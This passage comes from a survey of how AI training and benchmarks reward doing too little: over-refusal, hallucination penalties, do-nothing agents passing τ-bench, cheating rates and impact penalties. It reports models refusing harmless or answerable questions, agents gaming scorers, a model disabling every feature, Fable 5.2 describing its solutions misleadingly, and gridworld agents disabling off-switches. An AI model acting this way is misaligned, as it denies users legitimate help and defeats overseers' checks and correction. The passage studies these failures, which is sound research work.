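| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

No method was significantly better than the original model overall. FLAME looks more accurate on the questions it attempted, but only because it declined more of them. There were two small exceptions on long answers. FAITH was more precise on biographies after filtering for relevance, a gain that Amatya and colleagues dismiss as a product of its brevity, and FactGRPO gained 0.017 on a combined measure of precision and detail.

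These results don't show that the original methods fail at full strength. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, updated only a small set of added weights, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. In that shortened run, FactGRPO's biography precision rose by 1.1 points, compared with the 21.2 points Chen and colleagues report. The reproduction is stronger evidence about the scoring, because leaving out refusals affects the calculation in the same way however much training a model gets.

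### Refusing questions the model can answer

A model may refuse far more often than the reward alone would justify, partly because declining is easy to learn. In Wang and colleagues' training, the rate of wrong answers to trivia questions fell sharply in the first 40 steps while accuracy hardly moved. Accuracy did not clearly rise until the rate of wrong answers levelled off.

Che and colleagues explain how this early shift can go too far. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and the penalty for each error is 4.5 points. Answering earns 0.45 points on average on the first kind of question and −3.4 on the second, so the best policy is to answer only the first kind. But if the model begins by answering everything, it loses about 1.5 points per question on average, and the quickest way to improve its score is to become less likely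 to answer questions of either kind.

That general reluctance is hard to reverse. If P is the probability of answering, each training update to the choice of whether to answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, a term meant to keep a model close to its original version. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on this choice contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the effect of the reward.

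The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model's first token had to be a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs. The model still knew most of the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer those questions.

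A control version removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones.

A larger, seven-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten training steps. It gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the easy questions. Developers who stopped training before it recovered would have seen the reward rise towards zero, which looks like progress.

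GRPO can also change the threshold itself, because dividing by the spread of rewards hides the size of a penalty, as it does with charges for tool calls. When a model almost always declines, a group may contain only one attempt. The size of that attempt's advantage is then the same whether it is right or wrong, and whether the error penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. If the designer chose a penalty of 4.5 so that the model would decline when less than 82% sure, training would then encourage it to answer when it is 50% to 82% sure.

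Che and colleagues built their training mixtures so that answering every question would lose points, and they tested only one family of models on short factual questions. They note that other teams have reduced hallucination with λ = 1 without runaway refusal, possibly because answering every question in those teams' training data would not have lost points.

### Asking for confidence instead

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. The software that runs the finished model then withholds answers below a chosen threshold. The report earns

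1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best report is the true chance of being right, so the model has no reason to exaggerate or understate it.

Used alone, this score also rewards a degenerate minimal behaviour, which is to always answer wrongly and report zero confidence. A model that does this earns a perfect 1, while a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness. At the weight of 2 that they used, the honest model earns 1.39 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 1.

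In three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a simple trained probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

### Safety training and harmless requests

Refusal became a concern in safety training before these experiments on factual questions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that one of their earlier assistants had often given evasive replies to controversial questions. Crowdworkers had rated evasive replies to harmful requests highly. Researchers now call it over-refusal when a model rejects harmless requests, especially those that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

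Rewards can directly encourage refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) score the safety of an answer to a harmful prompt as 1 minus its harmfulness, so a plain refusal scores close to the maximum. To keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals, they also include harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

Even with harmless prompts mixed in, a model that can't tell them from harmful ones may score best by refusing both. Suppose a full answer scores 0.8 on a harmless prompt and 0.1 on a harmful one, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1. If a share b of similar-looking prompts are harmless, then compared with refusing, answering gains 0.6b on average from the harmless prompts and loses 0.9(1 − b) from the harmful ones, so it scores higher only if b is above 60%. Below that, the best policy is to refuse all of them, including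 the harmless ones.

### Refusal that spreads between similar prompts

Over-refusal also appears where no reward is involved, which suggests another cause. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to imitate 20,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. The two larger models then rejected over 90% of toxic prompts. Rejection of harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

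Lu and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it processes in a similar way. They measured this similarity by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each example would change the model. Toxic and toxic-looking prompts had highly similar gradients throughout training, while the gradients of ordinary prompts were less similar to those of either group.

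Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how refusal spreads by rewriting harmful training prompts to make them harmless. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one for help opening it legally. When they trained a model only on refusals, it refused all the rewritten prompts. This result fits either explanation, because nothing in the training discouraged refusing everything. When they added ordinary harmless examples to the training, the model refused 71% of the rewritten prompts and 45% of much looser versions. Refusals fell with distance from the original prompts, as the similarity explanation predicts.

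They then compared two sets of harmless training examples: Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and a set of 248 examples built from the rewritten harmful prompts.

| Training of Llama 3 | School maths refused (%) | Hard borderline prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Imitation, general examples | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
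| Imitation, matched examples | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, general examples | 0 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 0 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

The matched examples greatly reduced refusals with about one-ninetieth as much data, although the model also answered harmful prompts more often. Similar wording plausibly explains refusals of database questions, which use words such as "inject" and "drop", but it is a less convincing explanation for refusing 96% of school maths problems. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keywords, which can misclassify some replies.

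A model that learns to refuse with one prompt does not always refuse with another. In half of their training prompts, Wang and colleagues instructed the model to admit when it didn't know the answer. When they removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions, so it had learned to refuse only when instructed to.

Both explanations can be true. Similarity determines which prompts a model has trouble telling apart, and a reward can make refusal the better choice for the whole group. The similarity explanation has stronger support in supervised training, because the over-refusal appeared there without any reward for safety. It is unclear how much each contributes in reinforcement learning. An experiment could vary the reward for refusing while keeping the prompts fixed, and check whether the model refuses harmless prompts more or less often.

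### Reducing over-refusal

Some remedies teach the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that refusals can persist even when training includes these borderline prompts with correct, helpful answers. Gradients from harmful prompts point in much the same direction, perhaps because refusals are repetitive, and their combined effect can outweigh the helpful examples. Their method removes that shared direction from the updates for borderline prompts and trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently.

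On a hard set of borderline prompts, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26%. Ordinary training on 500 examples, 100 of them borderline, raised this to 66%, and the full method reached 77%. Most of the improvement came from adding good examples. The safety score on a set of harmful requests was 96% in all three cases. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these refusal rates are weak evidence about current products.

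Other remedies change how training rewards safe answers. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a move from refusal training, which teaches a model to decide whether to comply, to what it calls safe completions. The newer approach penalises unsafe content in the answer and rewards safe answers for how helpful they are. A refusal can still receive credit if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative, but a bare refusal no longer gets the highest score just for being safe. This addresses the incentive to refuse more directly than adding harmless prompts does.

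Kim and Kumar instead try to make the model consider a request more carefully before deciding. On harmful prompts, they reward it for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. They report that their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and refusals better than other open models of its size, and performed about as well as a seven-billion-parameter model from earlier work. The approach could make monitoring harder, because harmful reasoning would no longer be a reliable sign that a model is about to give a harmful answer.

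## Observation: benchmark audits and products in use

Most of the training experiments used small open models on maths, trivia or simulated robots. Benchmark audits and product reports cover larger models doing work closer to what people pay for, such as changing an airline booking or editing a company's code. Product reports are less useful for finding causes, partly because a product can change in several ways at once.

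### An empty reply that passes

τ-bench tests agents that handle customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. At the end, the scorer compares the database with the state it should be in. In some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In these cases the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes, as does one that looks up the booking, reads the rules and explains the refusal.

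Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent probably did make some correct changes, but we can't tell that from its score alone.

The score also makes it hard to compare working agents. The table gives three invented examples, using the real share of no-change tasks.

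| Agent | No-change tasks passed | Other tasks passed | Airline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Bold | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Timid | 100% | 30% | 57% |

The timid agent scores 13 points higher than the bold one but completes a quarter fewer of the changes that customers are entitled to. An airline might still prefer it, since changing a non-refundable ticket by mistake costs money. But a developer who saw only the total score could think the agent had become better at making changes.

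Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. In some tasks the right answer is that no answer exists, and the language model judging the agent's replies accepted empty replies. An agent that did nothing passed about 4.4% of the tasks.

An agent can also exploit τ-bench by writing too much. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the scorer only checks whether the agent's replies contain a piece of text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database and changed nothing would pass those tasks too, and would score 40% on the airline tasks overall.

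### Still there in 2026

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran an empty record of actions through τ-bench's released scorer. The empty record passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%) because those tasks require neither a database change nor an answer. This is about two tasks fewer than the 2025 figure implies.

The scorer did catch active mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted one database change in a successful run, the score fell from 1 to 0, and a wrong answer had the same effect. The fault is therefore in the choice of tasks. When the right outcome is to change nothing, the final state can't show whether the agent worked that out.

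The flaw makes little difference on the retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 73% on a sample of 15 retail tasks and 87% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the same test. That difference, which is due to chance, is three times the do-nothing agent's score. Zhang and colleagues did not test the airline tasks, where the flaw was much larger, or the successor benchmark τ²-bench, so their result does not show whether later versions fixed it.

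They found a more serious version of the problem in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service and submits them with a log of what it did. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the log but never compared the records with the correct ones. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

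A real model, GPT-4o, also submitted empty files in 16 of 30 runs of one task when Zhang and colleagues let it control the whole process. It logged that it could not fetch the data. In all 30 runs, the model first asked for page 0, although the pages start at 1. In the 14 successful runs, it tried page 1 after three or four errors. In the 16 failures, it repeated the same request four to nine times and then gave up. The error message also included a flag suggesting that it try again.

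GPT-4o's empty files therefore resulted from its failure to recover from an error. Nothing suggests that it had learned to submit empty files for credit, although training on the original scorer could have taught a model to do so.

### Reporting what doing nothing scores

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark developers. One item is to report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, alongside those of real agents. The original τ-bench results did not include any trivial agents, and neither did those of several other well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and WebArena.

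A do-nothing score takes almost no work to produce, since it doesn't require running a model. Reporting one would have exposed the airline problem at once, because readers would have seen 38% for doing nothing next to 35% for GPT-4o.

Subtracting the do-nothing score from every result would not solve the problem, because the timid agent in the table would still outscore the bold one, 19 to 6. Developers could instead report no-change tasks separately. They could also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. Doing nothing would then score zero, but an agent that refuses only when it should would still get credit.

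Other shortcuts need their own baselines. For example, testing with an empty submission would not have caught the GPU kernel that returned its input unchanged, or an agent that prints the whole database.

### Word limits in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained why Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and editing software, had become worse for some users. It traced the complaints to three product changes, none of them a training reward: a default setting, a bug and an instruction to the model.

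| Change | In force | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | The product seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts after a break | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Worse coding |

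The word limits were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model. The instructions were to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added the limits because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in its 20 April release, four days after introducing them.

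This is better evidence than most product reports provide, because Anthropic could change one line and rerun the test. But the drop appeared in only one evaluation, and a company that runs many will see some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also says that the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so they might have caused less by themselves.

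A loss this small is easy to miss. For example, a new instruction might lower an agent's task completion rate from 70% to 67%. If the agent is tested with and without the instruction on separate samples of tasks, each sample must have just over 1,900 tasks before the drop is twice its standard error. Using the same tasks for both reduces that number, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still miss the drop. The first tests may also have lacked the kind of task that the limits affected.

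Anthropic does not explain how the limits made coding worse. Perhaps the model uses the text between tool calls to plan its next step or note what it has found. The final answer could exceed 100 words if the task required it, but the 25-word limit on text between tool calls had no such exception.

Trained length penalties can also reduce accuracy, but their effects are harder to reverse. Anthropic could remove the instruction quickly, whereas a developer would have to retrain a model that had learned to write too little. Anthropic also trained Opus 4.7 to be less wordy, but it does not describe that training or link it to the complaints, so its account provides no evidence about how length penalties affect large commercial models.

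### The lower effort setting

The change to reasoning effort was a more deliberate trade-off. This setting, which users can change, controls how much the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default.

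Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default after more customers said they would rather start there and lower the effort for simple tasks.

Most users stayed on medium, but this is weak evidence that they were happy with it, because people often leave defaults alone. The complaints are also weak evidence that most users were unhappy, since satisfied users had little reason to write in. Having a random sample of users try both settings would have provided better evidence.

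The model still did the work at the lower setting, and Anthropic had accepted a small loss in quality in advance, so the setting was not a degenerate minimum. The company and many of its customers disagreed about how much quality a shorter wait was worth.

### What users can and cannot notice

Complaints about Claude Code had begun by early March, so an instruction introduced on 16 April cannot explain most of them. Anthropic says it found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

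A single user could hardly have detected a 3% drop. For someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day, a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% would mean about one extra failure every three days. Users who noticed a sudden decline were probably seeing the effect of something else, or doing tasks on which the loss was much larger than average.

Complaints that a model has become lazy are a poor guide to the cause. A model that seems to do less may have a lower effort setting, an instruction to be brief, missing context or a harder task than usual, or it may have learned to do less from a penalty in training. These causes can look identical to users. For example, one bug made Claude Code forgetful by deleting the reasoning behind the model's earlier actions, and no user could have seen the deletion.

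Comparing groups of users can narrow down the causes. None of the three changes affected developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API. If those developers had reported a similar decline, the models would have been a likelier cause. But the two groups use the models for different work, so a difference between them would be weak evidence at best.

User reports revealed problems that testing had missed. One bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find and fix the problems.

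In real work, a minimal solution can also leave a team without a working product. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, relays an account from a developer named Jacob, whose team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review. Everything stopped working because the model had disabled every feature, marking each one to be turned on again after the fixes were done. This resembles the program repairs that removed faults by deleting code.

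The story doesn't show how often this happens or what caused it. Switching off a vulnerable feature until someone repairs it can be sensible, and the markers suggest that the model may have meant the shutdown to be temporary. If the team had asked the model to make the product secure without saying that it had to keep running, the instructions would be partly to blame.

### Cheating less or trying less

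Outside researchers can learn more by running a released model and changing one thing at a time. In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, a group that tests whether AI agents cheat, did this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as peralice reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The group used a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% of runs with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

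The added line probably caused the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating rate, since nothing else in the prompt changed. But the cheating rate does not distinguish runs where a model solved the task honestly from runs where it gave up, so an agent that did nothing would have a cheating rate of zero.

A penalty on cheating could lead a model to give up. Suppose a model scores 1 for an honest solution, 0 for stopping and −1 for cheating. On a hard task, it has a 10% chance of solving the problem honestly and a 20% chance of cheating. Carrying on would score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average, so stopping scores higher. If there were no way to cheat, carrying on would score 0.1 on average. Cheating rates cannot show whether Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 with such a penalty.

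The same doubt applies to low cheating rates across a whole benchmark. On a benchmark Goodhart Labs was developing, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while the next lowest, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. The gap could reflect more honest work or less effort. Reporting how often each model finished the task honestly, alongside how often it cheated, would show which.

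Stopping is still better than cheating if the model reports that it has not solved the problem. peralice found that Fable 5.2 was not always candid about its solutions. In some runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the solution did.

To find out whether a penalty on cheating makes a model give up, someone would have to train the same model with and without the penalty and compare how long each version keeps working when a shortcut is available. Only Anthropic can do that with Fable 5.2, but other researchers could try it with an open model.

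## Low-impact objectives: when doing nothing is the intended default

In the cases so far, a system did less than its designer wanted, but some safety researchers deliberately make inaction the default because an agent's actions can cause damage that nobody thought to forbid. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may break a vase on the way. Its designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but could not list everything else the robot should leave alone.

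An impact penalty replaces that list with a general charge for changing the world. The reward becomes

R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where s is the current state of the world, b is the baseline (the state to compare it with) and d measures how far apart the two are. Most published proposals fit this form, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

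The penalty still allows changes that the task requires. An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette, but an agent with a penalty will make it if the reward is large enough. The penalty still deters a robot from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

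### What to compare the world with

An agent that keeps the world at the baseline pays nothing. The choice of baseline therefore decides what counts as leaving things alone.

| Baseline | Compares the world now with | Penalty for never acting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent started | depends on what has changed by itself |
| Inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had never acted | zero |
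| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | zero |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small simulated grids with conveyor belts. In one grid, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person who will eat it, and the agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. Under the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. This is interference, where an agent prevents changes unrelated to its task. The same agent would rescue a vase that its owner was throwing away.

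Another belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent takes the vase off, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. If the penalty for an intact vase is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, putting it back avoids up to 15 points of penalty and loses none of the reward.

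*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which removes this incentive. The penalty applies to each action only once, when the agent takes it. After that, the comparison world also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

A vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, so comparing only the next moment would miss damage that happens later. Both teams therefore simulate what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing more.

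Designers sometimes want an agent to offset its effects, though. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that lets an agent clean up after itself without undoing its task.

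### How to measure the change

A simple measure of impact is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

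d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. The value reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, and in some versions it falls with the number of steps required. For example, three vases that can each be intact or broken have eight possible states, all reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase leaves four states reachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one, so d is 0.875.

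Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to earn after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

divided by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) and multiplied by λ. If an agent could earn 10 and 6 on two extra goals by doing nothing, and 7 and 5 after breaking a machine, the penalty is 4/16, or 0.25λ. The idea is that damage which hinders many arbitrary goals probably also hinders the goal that the designer meant to write down.

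This measure counts gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, so that it discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch would make the agent more able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise that. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains also discourages desirable changes.

In most of Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent can then pursue no other goal, so every Q_i falls to zero and the penalty is λ. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, and if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, even when finishing harms nothing.

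### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several agent designs on five grids. In four of them, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch or stop a pallet on its way to someone, respectively. In the fifth, it should take a vase off a conveyor belt and leave it off.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
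| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

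As expected from the theory, the inaction baseline led to offsetting, the starting-state baseline led to interference with the pallet, and agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains as well as losses.

In the off-switch test, the agent cannot both accept shutdown and reach its goal, so the best it can do is nothing. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned by trial and error, without simulating future steps, left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At that weight, it would not have reached a goal in the other tests either.

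These experiments are good evidence about which designs fail, since each grid isolates one failure. They are weaker evidence about whether the successful designs would work elsewhere. The agents that passed all five tests planned with a perfect model of their world. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the best penalty weight for each grid using a score that included the side effects, and a designer who could not list the side effects would not have that score.

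### When every action counts as large

An impact penalty can stop an agent from acting even when all its options are harmless. Lindner and colleagues call this the inaction incentive. Many real systems are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance can grow into a large difference. A robot that moves a chair may change the weather a month later. If the penalty is based on a detailed comparison of the world with and without the action, almost any action has a large measured impact, and only doing nothing avoids the penalty.

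In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) illustrate the difficulty with an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter chooses a different candidate partly because breakfast included apricots, and this changes the result of a close election. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election.

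Better prediction makes the problem worse. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of hitting a town next month, and whether it hits depends on whether an agent moves a chair. An agent that can't trace the connection puts the chance at 10% either way, so it expects moving the chair to have no impact. An agent with a perfect weather model predicts that the storm will hit only if it moves the chair, so it assigns the same action the largest possible impact. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, because it has to foresee real damage to avoid it.

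Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty depends on how much the AI changes the probabilities of these variables' values, so the positions of individual atoms no longer matter. This helps, but Lindner and colleagues reply that chaotic effects such as weather can appear in broad variables too. They suggest averaging over all disturbances that do not come from the agent, so that a chaotic system would look much the same whether or not the agent acted. They knew of no impact penalty that did this.

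The incentive to do nothing matters most when the penalty falls on ordinary actions. An agent can't do any task if simply moving has a large measured impact, but a penalty that is large only for firing a weapon works as intended.

### Choosing the weight

Lowering λ lets a stalled agent act again, but it may then act carelessly. Suppose a robot can take a careless route that earns 1.0, take a careful one that earns 0.9, or stay put and earn nothing. If the impacts of the two routes are 0.8 and 0.5, the careless route scores 1 − 0.8λ and the careful one 0.9 − 0.5λ. The careful route beats the careless one when λ is above 1/3 and beats staying put when λ is below 1.8, which leaves the designer plenty of room for error.

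In a more sensitive world, both routes might have high impact scores, such as 1.0 and 0.95. The careful route now beats the careless one only when λ is above 2, but it scores worse than staying put once λ passes about 0.95, so no value of λ selects it. As the designer raises λ, the robot takes the careless route until λ reaches 1 and then stops moving.

More generally, the careful route wins for some λ only if it earns more reward per unit of impact than the careless one. In the first case it earns 1.8 per unit against 1.25, and in the second about 0.95 against 1.0. Background impact lowers the upper end of the range of λ for which the careful route wins. If acting at all added 1.0 to both impacts in the first case, that range would run only from 1/3 to 0.6. At an added impact of 2.2, it would vanish.

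A limit on impact could work when a penalty doesn't. In the sensitive world, a cap of 0.97 on the impact of each run rules out the careless route and allows the careful one, but the designer would have to know the impacts very precisely to set it.

A natural way to choose λ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Starting higher than necessary only makes the search take longer. Turner and colleagues favour this approach because it reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

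Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same procedure but conclude that it does not seem especially safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next step might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Smaller steps help if a narrow safe range exists. In the sensitive world above there is none, so the system's first action is to take the careless route, however small the steps.

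### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, and for reaching an exit. Fragile green patterns have no effect on the reward, so damage to them is a side effect. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

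The penalty was simple and used a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ points for each cell that changed from its starting state, excluding the goals and the agent's own position, and got the points back if it restored the cell. The table gives averages over 100 levels, with harm as a share of the maximum possible.

| Task | λ | Share of task done | Harm to green | Harm to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
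| Building, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | |
| Removal, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | |
| Removal, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat more careful. On the removal task, a λ of 1 reduced harm by 30% but the amount of work by only 8%. On the building task, raising λ from 1 to 2 reduced both by a little over a third, as if the agent were doing less of everything.

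With spawners, the penalty increased harm to the yellow patterns tenfold. New yellow cells count as departures from the starting state, so the agent had an incentive to destroy them. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. At a λ of 1.5, the harm fell back to about the level measured for untouched patterns, but the agent completed only 1% of its task.

On levels where the agent only had to reach the exit, a penalty weight (λ) of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%. Harm to green patterns did not fall (0.62 without the penalty and 0.65 with it). A penalty can therefore remove nearly all of an agent's usefulness without making it safer. Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect their simple penalty to do well in changing environments, and meant it as a baseline for others to beat.

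In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) beat it on some tasks with attainable utility preservation. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the original method, so they used a single extra goal, which a neural network generated from what the agent saw while exploring at random. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

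| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Removal, easy | about the same | about 75% |
| Building, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Building, spawners | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

On the building task with spawners, an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues' own agent learned faster once its penalty applied, so they suspect that the penalty also happened to guide learning. These results show that avoiding side effects need not reduce an agent's performance.

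The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight per run. Side effects tended to increase with more training levels but stayed below those of the unpenalised agent.

The agent's behaviour was still sensitive to the penalty weight, λ, which Turner and colleagues normally raised gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. When the final value was 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. The researchers explain that if side effects are penalised too heavily before the agent has had time to adapt, it chooses inaction to escape the penalty. Gradually increasing the penalty also got the ANYmal robot to walk.

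### Language-model agents

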